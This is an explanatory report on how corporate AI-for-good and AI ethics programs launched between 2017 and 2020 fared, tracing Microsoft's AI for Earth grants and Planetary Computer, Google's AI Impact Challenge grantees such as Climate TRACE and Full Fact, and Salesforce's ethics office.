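# What became of the AI for good and AI ethics programs that tech companies launched between 2017 and 2020

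## What the companies launched and why

Between 2017 and 2020 the largest American technology companies started many programs to use artificial intelligence for social benefit, or at least to keep it from doing harm. Google, Microsoft and IBM gave money, computing time and staff time to scientists and charities. Several companies hired people to study the harms of their own products. Some appointed boards of outsiders, paid for university research, or publicly promised not to sell certain tools. No law required any of this. By late 2026 a few of the programs had finished on schedule, some had grown, and others had disappeared, including an outside board at Google that lasted little more than a week.

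Between 2017 and 2020, "AI" mostly meant machine learning, software that learns from examples to recognize a face, rank a news feed or predict a flood. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. The worries behind the companies' programs were therefore mostly about bias, surveillance, weapons and false news, and much less about developers losing control of their systems.

### Why the launches came when they did

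The public mood had turned against tech companies. After the 2016 American election, Facebook admitted that Russian operatives had used its platform to reach voters, and in March 2018 newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. A month earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published *Gender Shades*, which tested face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women in up to 35% of cases, compared with under 1% for lighter-skinned men. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, interpreted the new ethics codes and research on "AI for good" as two reactions to the same debate about AI's risks.

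Then the companies' own employees began to protest. Google agreed not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, after employees objected. Workers at Microsoft soon asked their chief executive to drop all contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports immigrants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift*. Amazon employees wanted the company to stop selling its facial recognition service to police (Gray, 2018, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*). At Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, more than 650 employees signed a petition about contracts with Customs and Border Protection, the border agency that was then separating migrant children from their parents. Meyer (2018), in *Salesforce Employees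 Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities*, quotes their complaint that the company's values were easy to uphold only while nobody tested them. A year later, Fortune (2019) listed protests over issues ranging from Amazon's energy supply to a censored Google search engine for China.

Petitions like these carried weight because the companies were competing to hire the people who signed them, especially researchers. Many researchers wanted to work on AI for social good. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, counted 18 papers on the theme at major conferences in 2008 and 246 in 2019. Mojsilović (2017) recalled in *Science for Social Good* that more than 300 students applied in under a month after IBM advertised fellowships on Twitter for the pilot of its own program. According to the CV of the program's other co-director, Varshney (2026),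 students from its projects on opioid prescriptions, social entrepreneurs and United Nations development goals moved on to Apple, Tesla and eBay. A program of this kind therefore gave a company access to people its rivals wanted to hire. This does not prove that recruitment was the purpose, and IBM did not give it as a reason for its program.

Fear of regulation is harder to document as a motive, since companies don't announce that they are funding a program to head off a law. But the threat of regulation was real. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Rules on decisions made by algorithms were still limited. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, found it surprising that companies had no duty to report which decisions they left to software, and discussed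 proposals to change that, including a regulator for algorithms modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Critics connected the timing of the programs with this motive and accused companies of ethics washing, or using ethics programs to improve their image or avoid regulation without changing what they do.

The companies said, more simply, that they had rare skills and wanted to show what those skills could do for society. Mojsilović wrote that donating money does not always have a lasting effect, and that IBM's 3,000 research scientists could give something better, their science. IBM's pilot ran in 2016, before most of the scandals and before the employee protests of 2018, so the backlash cannot explain everything. The backlash is a much better explanation at Salesforce, where the petition came in June 2018 and the ethics office in December. Even there, the launch statement does not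 mention the border, and an advisory council for the office already existed, so the planning must have begun somewhat earlier.

### Five kinds of program

The launches fall into five kinds, which differ in what the company gives up.

- Grants and in-house projects. In an AI for good program the company gives money, computing or staff time to apply AI to social, health or environmental problems. *IIT Kanpur Consulting Group* (2020) gives two examples from India: Google's flood forecasts in the state of Bihar, and a mental health app from a group at Microsoft Research.
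- Ethics teams, whose members have the job of studying or reducing the harms of their own company's AI. Some also run ethics reviews, internal checks of a project or product against the company's stated AI principles.
- Outside boards, whose members the company appoints from beyond its own staff to advise on or review its AI work.
- Funding for universities and for joint bodies that several companies support together.
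- Public pledges. These are voluntary commitments, promises that no law obliges the company to make or keep.

The table lists fifteen of the better-known launches and what the companies promised at the time. The Partnership on AI came a few months before the rest.

| Date | Company and program | Kind | Promised money or staff | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft: Partnership on AI | Joint body | Funding from members, no total | Study AI's effects and develop shared good practice |
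| June 2017 | IBM: Science for Social Good | In-house projects | Volunteer scientists and student fellows, 12 projects in 2017 | Use science on problems such as hunger, poverty and disease |
| July 2017 | Microsoft: AI for Earth | Grants | $2 million, raised in December 2017 to $50 million over five years | Apply AI to climate, water, farming and biodiversity |
| October 2017 | DeepMind (owned by Google's parent company): Ethics & Society | Ethics team | About 25 staff within a year, six outside fellows | Study AI's effects on society and help engineers put ethics into practice |
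| April 2018 | Axon, a maker of police equipment: AI ethics board | Outside board | A panel of outside experts | Advise on AI in police products |
| May 2018 | Microsoft: AI for Accessibility | Grants | $25 million over five years | Build tools for people with disabilities |
| June 2018 | Google: AI Principles | Pledge | None | Set goals for AI and rule out some uses, including weapons |
| September 2018 | Microsoft: AI for Humanitarian Action | Grants | $40 million over five years | Help with disasters, refugees, children's needs and human rights |
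| October 2018 | Google: AI Impact Challenge | Grants | $25 million | Fund outside groups that use AI on social problems |
| December 2018 | Salesforce: Office of Ethical and Humane Use | Ethics team | A chief officer and an office, no sum | Develop a framework for the ethical use of technology across the company |
| January 2019 | Facebook: ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich | University funding | $7.5 million over five years | Support independent research on AI ethics |
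| March 2019 | Amazon, with the US National Science Foundation: Fairness in AI | University funding | Up to $10 million over three years | Support research on fairness in AI |
| March 2019 | Google: Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Outside board | Eight members | Advise on hard cases under the AI Principles |
| January 2020 | Microsoft: AI for Health | Grants | $40 million over five years | Support medical research and fairer access to care |
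| June 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft: facial recognition | Pledges | None | Leave the general-purpose market (IBM), or keep the tools from police for a year (Amazon) or until a federal law (Microsoft) |

Microsoft accounted for $155 million of the roughly $197 million promised, nearly four fifths. All of the promised money was for work outside the companies' own products. The companies published no budgets for their ethics teams, boards and pledges, which might have interfered with a product or a sale. They may still have spent money on these, including on salaries, but outsiders can't check whether that spending fell.

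The table omits some important teams. Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter each had ethics teams that formed inside the product organization, without a public promise of money or headcount that the company could be held to.

### How to tell whether a program lasted

Unlike ordinary products, these programs can't be judged by their sales. Berendt explained that the people "AI for good" is supposed to help generally don't pay for it, so there is no market price to measure its value by. The field also didn't agree on what "good" meant. Shi and colleagues thought this vagueness might be a strength because it let more researchers in, but eight years later it mostly makes the results harder to judge.

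This report mainly uses four measures to assess the programs. Money is how much the company paid out compared with how much it promised. Staff is the number of people whose job is to work on the program. Authority is the power to change, delay or stop a product, contract or publication, and it depends on who can overrule the people who hold it. Output is what the program produced, such as research papers, software, completed reviews or a service that people use.

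A program can do well on some of these and badly on others, as Salesforce's did. Fortune (2018) reported that after the June 2018 petition, the chief executive, Marc Benioff, refused to cancel the border contracts, while the company pledged $1 million to help the affected families. In December, Salesforce (2018) named Paula Goldman, from the investment firm Omidyar Network, as its first chief ethical and humane use officer, reporting to the chief equality officer. Goldman still leads the office in late 2026 and uses that title in *Manage the Machine* (Goldman, 2026), a guide to using AI at work published in September. Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing features before release in its 2026 fiscal year, according to its *Trust in the Era of Agents*. The company attributes these reviews to Goldman's office in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot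 for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks.

The staff and output of Salesforce's ethics office have lasted, but there is no clear evidence that it has authority over the question that set off the 2018 protests. In February 2026 more than 1,400 Salesforce employees backed a letter asking Benioff to cancel any potential business with ICE, after reports that the company was pitching its technology to the agency, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026). TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* reports that the letter warned that the company's AI agents could automate work such as handling tips from the public, in breach of Salesforce's own policies on ethical use. Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes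 the office as a central body that "guides" the design, development and use of the company's technology, which is weaker than having the power to decide. The office may have stopped sales that outsiders never heard about, but 610 reviews do not show that it can stop one the chief executive wants, and the employees took their objection to him.

This report uses four labels for programs that did not simply continue. A completed program delivered what it promised and ended on schedule. An absorbed program stopped existing separately, but some of its staff or duties moved elsewhere in the company. A closed team, board or program ended with no clear successor. A reversed pledge is one that the company withdrew or acted against.

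IBM's Science for Social Good appears to have ended in 2023 without an announcement, so it probably counts as closed. It paired IBM scientists and visiting students with a charity or public agency that had a problem involving data. In the pilot, 36 researchers volunteered on six projects, one of which used machine learning to look for carriers of the Zika virus. Futurism (2017) reported that IBM planned 12 more projects for 2017, each tied to at least one of the United Nations' development goals. A typical project helped Neighborhood Trust, a New York nonprofit, improve an app that used low-wage workers' spending and income records to warn them before they fell into debt.

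The program's founders, Varshney and Mojsilović, wrote in *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) that nearly everything in the wider movement, including the work of their own program and its 36 fellows up to then, had been a small custom-made demonstration, and that arguably no project had yet had a measurable and lasting impact. They blamed the way projects were set up. Each one started from scratch with a new partner, and when the volunteers moved on, the charity had to maintain the software without the staff to do it. They proposed shared, open software that many charities could adapt, with foundations helping to pay for it. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) makes a more fundamental objection, that a social good program should put social and political reform ahead of deploying technology at all. On either view, a long list of projects is weak evidence that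 anyone was better off.

### What the evidence leaves out

The dates of IBM's program are uncertain. IBM announced it in June 2017, but IBM (2024), in a profile of Varshney, dates its founding to 2016 and describes it in the present tense. Varshney lists his time as co-director as 2015 to 2023, which suggests that the program ended in 2023. His students' projects also changed. In the summer of 2017 they worked on hunger, illiteracy and opioids, and in the summer of 2023 all six worked on language models or other generative AI. The program's people seem to have moved on to other work, but this is an inference from a CV. Companies seldom announce that a program has ended, so there may be no better record for a small one.

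Funding totals can mislead in a different way, because technology companies often give part of a grant as cloud credits, which let the recipient use the company's computers free of charge up to a set value at list price. A credit costs the company less than its face value, can't pay anyone's salary, and gets the charity used to one supplier's service. A total that adds credits to cash can therefore overstate both what the company spent and what the recipient could do with the grant. Outsiders can't separate the credits from the cash unless the company publishes the split.

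The main source on an ethics team is often a leak. A departing employee talks to a reporter, or somebody passes on a memo, and the company then confirms a reorganization and says that the work continues elsewhere, which is sometimes true. Leaks also overrepresent dramatic cases, such as a team losing its leader in a public quarrel. Teams that shrink by a person or two a year, or that quietly keep doing their jobs, don't make the news. Published numbers have the opposite bias, because companies choose them. Otjacques pointed out that corporate reports in general are never neutral and that an omission can be part of the message. Salesforce's count of reviews is useful, but to judge the reviewers' authority, a reader would also need to know how many of those products they turned down.

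## Microsoft's AI for Earth and AI for Good grants

Microsoft promised more money than any other company in these years, through five grant programs called AI for Good. The first, AI for Earth, gave environmental scientists and conservation groups computing power and technical help. Alongside the grants, Microsoft developed the Planetary Computer, an online library of satellite images and other environmental data, and the AI for Good Lab, a group of Microsoft data scientists who work on projects with charities, universities and public agencies.

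### Tracing the $165 million

The first AI for Earth grants gave 20 applicants a total of $235,000 worth of computing, or just under $12,000 each on average. According to Microsoft's *AI for Earth can be a game-changer for our planet* (2017), the program had awarded more than 35 grants in more than 10 countries by December 2017, when the company's president, Brad Smith, raised its commitment to $50 million at a climate summit in Paris.

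The accessibility and humanitarian programs of 2018 brought the total to $115 million, according to Microsoft's *Using AI to help save lives*. The company added AI for Cultural Heritage in 2019 and announced AI for Health in January 2020, when it put the whole initiative at $165 million. The four programs other than AI for Cultural Heritage total $155 million, so that program must account for the remaining $10 million.

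That was a large sum for the field but a small one for Microsoft. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $33 million a year, compared with company revenue of $143 billion in fiscal year 2020.

Most of the help seems to have come in kind. *Microsoft investing $50 million in AI climate-change program* (2017) reported that the AI for Earth grants gave recipients free use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and of the company's mapping tools. For the humanitarian program, Computerworld (2018) quoted a Microsoft executive promising financial grants as well as technology and expertise. AI for Health offered cloud computing, the time of Microsoft's data scientists and "select cash grants", and the word "select" suggests that cash was the exception. None of these announcements gives separate figures for cash and services.

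Outsiders can't confirm that Microsoft spent the full $50 million it promised for AI for Earth. The company eventually counted more than 850 grants in 110 countries. If they had all been the size of the first 20, they would have cost about $10 million, a fifth of the promised amount. Later grants may well have been larger. The December 2017 plan also included bigger investments in the most promising projects and a new team of AI and sustainability specialists, which could have accounted for the rest.

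Free computing still removes a real obstacle for projects that process large amounts of data. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a land cover map of the United States that required more than 55 terabytes of aerial imagery. The mapmakers chose a cheaper model because a larger, more advanced one would have raised the computing bill by about 270% for a tiny gain in accuracy. Free computing does much less for a charity that has no engineer or no labeled photographs.

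### What the grants produced

The programs could change direction quickly. Ten weeks after launching AI for Health, Microsoft turned the program toward the pandemic with *Mobilizing AI for Health to fight against COVID-19* (2020). About a year after the launch, Microsoft counted over 180 health grants, but the number of grants is a poor measure of their effect.

The best-known product of AI for Earth is MegaDetector, a free program for sorting pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Wind and moving grass set the cameras off, so a survey can produce huge numbers of empty pictures that somebody has to look through. MegaDetector lets ecologists skip most of these by marking any animals, people and vehicles it finds, though it doesn't identify species.

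That limited aim helps explain why people outside Microsoft could use it, since detecting an animal works in new places more reliably than identifying its species. Many earlier studies of species-identification software had reported precision and recall above 90%, meaning it made few false identifications and missed few animals. But Kshirsagar and colleagues point out that those studies used pictures from the same cameras for both training and testing. The results were much worse on pictures from new cameras, and worse still in a new ecosystem.

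Wildlife agencies and conservation groups in many countries now use MegaDetector. Some of its original developers have left Microsoft and maintain it from outside, while the AI for Good Lab publishes its own newer versions. Because the code was open, work on the tool could continue without the grant program. MegaDetector is AI for Earth's clearest success, and probably not typical of what the program produced.

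For the typical project the best evidence comes from insiders. All but one of the 16 people who wrote *Becoming Good at AI for Good* worked at the lab, and they drew on two years of its projects. They give no formal procedure for choosing among applicants. Instead they list seven questions to work through with a partner organization, which is usually a charity or a public body:

- What will the partner do with the result, and who will use it?
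- What computers and storage does the partner have?
- Does the partner have anyone who could maintain the software afterward?
- Does the problem need new machine learning methods, which would add time and risk?
- How private are the data?
- How well has the partner documented the way it collected them?
- How can the partner's own expertise go into the model?

In practice, the lab had to persuade some partners to attempt something simpler. One organization wanted software that could infer a writer's subtle intentions from a sentence or two, but had only a small set of unlabeled documents to train it on. The lab convinced it to sort the texts by topic instead, helped it label them, and built a model that worked. In other cases, AI would not help yet. For example, a model can learn to recognize common fish in underwater video, but if the decision about a building project depends on spotting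 a very rare species, the partner may first have to spend a long time collecting pictures of it.

This is a sensible way to avoid failed projects, but it favors problems for which someone has already collected data, and these aren't necessarily the most important ones. The lab let its partners decide what counted as doing good. Kshirsagar and colleagues knew of the criticism that such projects can distract from the root causes of social problems, but they described their expertise as technical and mostly left that debate to others.

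They openly acknowledged that they knew little about their results. They wrote that there were many more press releases, blog posts and promising papers than working AI systems doing good in the world. The lab had to rely on its partners for news and often never saw what happened in the field. The outcomes partners cared about, such as fewer poached animals, were also several steps removed from what the model produced.

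In one of the paper's two case studies, the lab worked with the Carter Center, which compiles a weekly report on the war in Syria for United Nations committees, foreign ministries and aid groups. The lab built a model that sorts incoming reports of violence into categories such as shelling and aerial bombardment. The model was meant to save analysts thousands of hours, but the paper doesn't report how many it saved.

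In the other, a conservation group wanted to steer new solar and wind farms in India away from wildlife habitats, and first needed to know where the existing solar farms were. The lab started with 72 labeled locations in two states. It trained a model on free satellite images and found 1,422 solar installations across the country, which the group's analysts then checked. It chose free images so that the group could afford to update the map every year. The paper doesn't cover whether anyone moved a solar farm because of the map.

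Both cases also depended on what happened after the lab finished its part. The easiest way to deliver a project is to run the model once and hand over the results, but the lab warned that this may have no lasting effect. A model that runs continuously costs money every month and needs an engineer. One-off projects also mostly can't keep improving their models with new data from users, as companies do. Two years earlier, Varshney and Mojsilović had reached much the same view of IBM's projects and proposed a shared platform that many organizations could use. Microsoft was by then building one for environmental data.

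### The Planetary Computer

Microsoft announced the Planetary Computer in April 2020 as part of its environmental commitments. Satellites had produced far more data than most scientists could download or store, and the files came in many formats. Microsoft planned to copy the data to its own servers, convert them to common open formats, and build a catalog that people could search by place and date. Researchers' software could then request only the data it needed through an API.

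The project had high-level support at first. Its first head, Sánchez-Andrade Nuño, "started from zero" and had the budget to deliver one of Microsoft's four main environmental commitments, according to *Today is my last day leading Microsoft's Planetary Computer*, the farewell post he wrote a little over two years later.

Small users had free data but still needed someone to pay for the computers to analyze it. In April 2021 Microsoft therefore opened the Planetary Computer Hub, where people could run their own programs free of charge on machines close to the data. It included standard open-source tools and the graphics processors needed for machine learning. Wynn and Dockstader acknowledged in *Looking for an Alternative to the Microsoft Planetary Computer Hub?* that the Hub made it much easier for individual researchers to work with the data library, which had reached 24 petabytes. They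 work for Esri, a mapping software company that was promoting its own replacement for the Hub.

People did use the platform. Sánchez-Andrade Nuño wrote of millions of API calls a month. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many people used the platform, because one researcher's script can make thousands of calls in an afternoon. In the same post, he called the Planetary Computer a profitable business opportunity and argued that free, open data would attract customers for commercial services built on it.

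Microsoft then moved the Planetary Computer into Azure Space, the part of its cloud business that serves the space industry and users of satellite data. Microsoft presented the move as a way to give customers faster insights from observations of the Earth. The platform stayed free for a time. According to *Microsoft's Planetary Computer* (Briggs, 2024), in March 2024 the platform consisted of free visual tools, free APIs and an optional workbench that could involve charges.

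About three months later, on June 6, 2024, Microsoft retired the Hub. The data were still free, but people mid-project had to find somewhere else to analyze them. Esri's alternative added no charge of its own for people who already had an Esri license and an Azure account. Wynn and Dockstader give the example of a scientist at the Chesapeake Conservancy, an American nonprofit that has worked with a government agency and a university to map 206 counties in one-meter detail. An organization like that could manage the change. It would have been much harder for the Hub's intended users, such as graduate students and small charities without a cloud budget.

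In August 2024 Microsoft laid off several of the platform's engineers in a reorganization. One of them, Tom Augspurger, wrote in *What's Next? (2024 edition)* (Augspurger, 2024) that the project would go on without him. Such losses matter because a data library needs constant upkeep. In May 2023 Augspurger had already warned that his converted samples of a national water forecast would disappear because the team had no automatic process to keep them current.

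On June 17, 2025, a year after the Hub closed, Microsoft released a public preview of the paid version, Planetary Computer Pro, which lets organizations manage and analyze their own geospatial data alongside public data. In the announcement, Microsoft mentioned supply chains, climate risk and city planning. In a later post about a new feature, it used the example of a farm lender that wants a weekly check on the fields in its loan portfolio. Microsoft was still adding features in November 2026. The free catalog also remained available after the Hub closed, and OSGeo's *Microsoft's Planetary Computer*, a 2025 conference talk, invited anyone to use the catalog's data and APIs.

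As early as December 2017, Microsoft wrote that it would help successful AI for Earth projects turn their tools into commercial services, and that it might build some of the advances into its own platform. The Hub's users still have some reason to see it as a charitable project that a sales department took over. But Kshirsagar and colleagues thought the lack of a business model was a main reason such projects rarely last. A paid product gives Microsoft a reason to keep the servers running and the data fresh, and it may be why the free catalog still exists. This report classes the Hub as closed and the rest of the project as absorbed by Azure Space.

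### What became of the lab

The AI for Good Lab did better than the grants. It outlasted Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which worked on the company's own products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that Microsoft cut that team during its 2023 layoffs. The lab hired staff in Nairobi and expanded to Abu Dhabi, and in 2025 it ran a round of grants for projects in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. AI for Health became part of the lab's portfolio.

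The older kind of work has continued. Microsoft's *AI for Health* describes projects to search health data for the causes of disease and to help doctors read medical images. According to press coverage, the company's satellite work includes estimates of building damage, which aid agencies need quickly after a disaster. The lab had reason for caution here too, because Kshirsagar and colleagues had noted that models of building damage do much worse in places they were not trained on, even within the same region.

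In January 2025 Microsoft also set up the AI Economy Institute inside the lab, calling it a corporate think tank. The institute funds academic research on how AI affects work, education and productivity. Its chief economist is Frank Nagle, according to Microsoft's *AI Economy Institute*. In December 2026 the institute was inviting applications for fellowships on AI and employment, which *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) advertised at $75,000. Microsoft said the research would inform its strategy and public policy work, a purpose AI for Earth did not have when it gave ecologists computing time.

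The institute's best-known product is a series of reports on how many people use generative AI. The share of the world's working-age population using it rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The share was 27.5% in richer countries and 15.4% in poorer ones. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported that another edition, published in September, covered 147 economies.

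These figures are useful, and few other organizations could produce them. Microsoft's researchers take usage data from the company's own products and adjust it for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The adjustments matter most where few people use Microsoft products, so the estimates are probably weakest for poorer countries, which are the reports' main concern. Microsoft also has an interest in the subject because it sells AI. It publishes the results as a national "leaderboard" that ranks countries by use, so a ministry that wants its country to rise will need to get more people to use products like Microsoft's.

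Microsoft Elevate, which the company launched in July 2025, also mixes help and sales, but on a much larger scale. It replaced Microsoft Philanthropies and a team that supported nonprofits. It combines donations, technical support and sales to schools, community colleges and nonprofits, and Microsoft promised to put a share of the profits back into nonprofit programs. Microsoft said it would donate more than $4 billion over five years in cash and in AI and cloud technology, and would help 20 million people earn an AI skills credential within two years.

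The $4 billion is about 24 times the AI for Good promise, but the two aren't really comparable. Elevate took over donations Microsoft was already making, so some of the money is not new, and Microsoft again didn't say in its announcement how much would be cash. The programs also have different aims. AI for Earth paid for people to use AI on a particular problem, such as counting animals or mapping farmland, whereas Elevate mostly teaches people to use AI and supplies them with it. Schools that get free software and training may benefit a great deal and may also become Microsoft customers.

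Microsoft's effort has grown, and its purpose has changed. The lab still does the work it did in 2021, in more places, and MegaDetector and the free data catalog are still open to anyone. But most of what the company has added since 2024 is close to its own business: a paid data platform, research on AI adoption, and a donations program in the same organization as a sales team. The lab has probably lasted partly because it is useful to that business. The part that closed, the Hub, gave away computing that Microsoft could otherwise sell.

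## Google's AI Impact Challenge and its twenty grantees

Google held a competition and made a few large cash grants, whereas Microsoft gave away computing in hundreds of small grants. In October 2018 Google's charitable arm, Google.org, invited nonprofits, universities and social enterprises (businesses with a social purpose) to propose ways of using AI on social and environmental problems. Google received 2,602 applications from 119 countries, and in May 2019 it announced 20 winners, who would share $25 million.

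### How the competition worked

The grants ranged from roughly $500,000 to $2 million, according to VentureBeat. The average was $1.25 million, about a hundred times the average for the first AI for Earth grants and enough for a charity to pay a few engineers for a few years. Winners also got credit for Google's cloud services, coaching from its AI specialists and a place in a six-month training program. Google listed these separately from the $25 million, so its total is easier to interpret than Microsoft's.

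Google judged the proposals on feasibility, potential impact, potential to grow and responsible use of AI. It then published the lessons from the applications in *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*. The first was that machine learning is not always the right answer. Several applicants wanted to use deep learning to match people from underserved groups with legal information, when a set of rules would have been quicker and cheaper to build and easier to explain. Applicants working on disasters often had too few examples to train a model, because disasters are rare. Many organizations were also working on similar projects and could have shared resources, an approach Varshney and Mojsilović had proposed after their experience at IBM.

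More than half of the applications came from organizations with fewer than 25 employees, and 55% of the nonprofits that applied had never used AI. A third of the applications came from the United States, probably in part because the form was in English.

Google expected some of the projects to fail. Jacquelline Fuller, then the president of Google.org, told VentureBeat that in competitions like this one some ideas typically fail, others work only for the organization that tried them, and several "really hit it out of the park." Google would look for ways to expand the most successful ones. This is much like venture investing and is a reasonable way to make grants for untested technology, so a handful of failures among the twenty would not show that the program was bad.

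### What became of the twenty

Later records exist for six of the twenty projects or their organizations. The other fourteen are marked "unknown" in the table because they were not checked, and many may still be running.

| Grantee | Project | Status and latest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WattTime (US) | Estimate power plant emissions from satellite images | In use and much larger, as Climate TRACE |
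| Full Fact (UK) | Help fact checkers find and group claims | In use in June 2026, without Google's money |
| Wadhwani AI (India) | Identify cotton pests from photographs | In use in 2025, and part of a government system |
| Quill.org (US) | Give students feedback on their writing | Changed: adding generative AI in 2024 |
| HURIDOCS (Switzerland) | Search human rights documents | In use in 2023, with a new Google.org grant |
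| Rainforest Connection (US) | Detect threats to forests by sound | Organization active in September 2023 |
| Crisis Text Line (US), The Trevor Project (US), Eastern Health (Australia) | Crisis counseling and suicide prevention | Unknown |
| Fondation MSF (France), Nexleaf Analytics (US) | Choice of antibiotics; vaccine storage | Unknown |
| American University of Beirut (Lebanon), Makerere University (Uganda), Colegio Mayor de Nuestra Señora del Rosario (Colombia), Gringgo (Indonesia) | Irrigation; air pollution; illegal mines; plastic recycling | Unknown |
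| New York University (US), Pennsylvania State University (US) | Fire department response times; landslide warnings | Unknown |
| Hand Talk (Brazil), TalkingPoints (US), Skilllab (Netherlands) | Sign language; translation for parents and teachers; careers for refugees | Unknown |

Most of the evidence comes from Google or from the grantees, which have more reason to publicize projects that worked, so six out of twenty is not a success rate. *AI in Action*, a Google research brief (Gosselink, Brandt and colleagues, 2024), presented Quill.org and Climate TRACE as examples of AI at work. Google (2023) reported that Rainforest Connection's chief executive had spoken at the United Nations about detecting illegal logging. The speech is decent evidence that the organization exists, but it does much less to establish that its software protects forests.

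Google gave more money to some of the winners, as Fuller had said it would. Full Fact, Quill.org, Wadhwani AI and HURIDOCS won places in later Google.org programs. Makerere University won a second grant for an unrelated project on diagnosing disease with a phone and a microscope.

### WattTime and Climate TRACE

WattTime is a California nonprofit whose software lets smart devices use electricity when the grid is cleaner. The software needs data on power plant emissions, which were not public in many parts of the world. The $1.7 million grant paid for a joint project with the London think tank Carbon Tracker and the World Resources Institute, which maintains a global database of power plants.

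Carbon Tracker (2019) described the plan to estimate the carbon emissions of every large power plant in the world from satellite images. Infrared sensors can detect heat near a plant's smokestacks and cooling water intake, and ordinary images can show smoke. Software would estimate emissions by checking several of these signs against one another. The partners would publish the results so anyone could hold a polluting plant to environmental standards.

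Press coverage of the project attracted organizations that wanted to track other sources of emissions in the same way. In July 2020 they formed Climate TRACE, a coalition that includes former US vice president Al Gore, with WattTime as its secretariat. By November 2022 it had published estimates for more than 70,000 individual sources, including steel mills, ships and oil fields. It now has over 100 collaborating organizations and covers more than 744 million sources, according to WattTime's *Climate TRACE*. Since 2025 it has published data monthly, with a lag of about two months, and anyone can use the data for free.

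That is remarkable growth from $1.7 million, although the coalition has had other support since. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (2024), published in *Environmental Research Letters*, checked the accuracy of the coalition's 2019 estimates for American power plants by comparing them with those of Vulcan, an independent emissions dataset calibrated against atmospheric measurements.

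Climate TRACE had used an AI-based method for only 65 of the plants, or 3.7%. For these, its estimates were on average 1.1% below Vulcan's, but the standard deviation was 46.4%, so large overestimates and underestimates were mostly canceling out. If the differences followed a bell curve, about a third of the 65 estimates would differ from Vulcan's by more than 46%. The small average difference is encouraging for studying many plants together, but the estimates are much less useful for holding a particular plant to account, which was a main purpose of the grant.

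For the other 1,726 plants, or 96.3%, Climate TRACE had used a method without AI. Its estimates averaged 50.0% below Vulcan's, with a standard deviation of 117.7%, and only 151 of the plants came within 20%. The main cause was that Climate TRACE had applied one national average capacity factor to all of these plants. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates in a year as a share of what it could generate by running at full power all the time. If the average is 40%, a plant that actually runs at 80% emits twice the estimate, and a backup plant that runs at 5% emits an eighth of it.

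The part Google paid for did fairly well, and the problems came from a crude shortcut used wherever the AI method didn't cover. The shortcut was avoidable in the United States, where individual plants report their capacity factors. It's harder to know what the result implies for countries that publish little data, which are the ones WattTime originally wanted the satellites for, because researchers there have no comparable data to check the estimates against.

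The assessment covers one industry in one country and one year. WattTime says the coalition continues to improve its methods and data, so the current estimates may be better. Still, WattTime credits "satellites and AI" with measuring all 744 million sources, and the results for American power plants give reason to question how many of those estimates come from AI. Anyone relying on the figure for a single plant should first check which method produced it.

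### Full Fact

Full Fact is a British charity that checks claims by politicians, newspapers and social media users. Its Google prize was three years of funding and six months of full-time help from seven Google engineers. The charity and the engineers built tools that detect claims by leading politicians, group them by topic, and find similar claims in news coverage and parliamentary records. Fact checkers can then see which false claims are spreading, and where, without reading everything.

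Full Fact's *Funding* lists the charity's larger donations by year. It has three entries for the Impact Challenge, which total about £627,000. Google.org kept paying for the AI tools afterwards, partly through a fund at the Tides Foundation, and those later entries total about £1.46 million, more than twice the original prize.

In October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support. In 2024 the charity had received more than £1 million, over a third of its £2.9 million income, either directly from Google or through funds that Google supports. All of those grants had either ended without renewal or been cut. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, lists five payments totalling £848,507, the largest of which was £443,482 for the AI software. The rest of the money presumably came through other funds.

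Full Fact believes that Google and other large American tech companies felt a need to please the Trump administration, and that this fed a hostile view of fact checking. The timing fits, since Meta had ended its American fact-checking program earlier in 2025. But this is the charity's inference, and neither its announcement nor Tobitt's article includes an explanation from Google. Some of the grants may have reached the end of their terms, and Google.org had by then moved much of its attention to AI training and science. The political explanation is still possible, because a company that wanted to drop fact checking quietly could do so by letting grants expire.

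Full Fact's income rose slightly in 2025, to £3.05 million, and at least £360,000 of it still came from Google. But at the end of that year the charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt that it had kept all its main activities but was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier.

The software survived because Full Fact owns it. The charity can keep developing the tools and licensing them to fact checkers in other countries, though licensing has never come close to covering the costs. Users of Microsoft's Planetary Computer Hub, by contrast, depended on machines that Microsoft could switch off. Full Fact also kept other sources of money. More than 2,000 people were giving monthly by October 2025, and Meta still pays for fact checks outside the United States. In 2026 the charity won £400,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern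 Foundation for the first year of a project to measure how accurate and reliable AI models like ChatGPT are.

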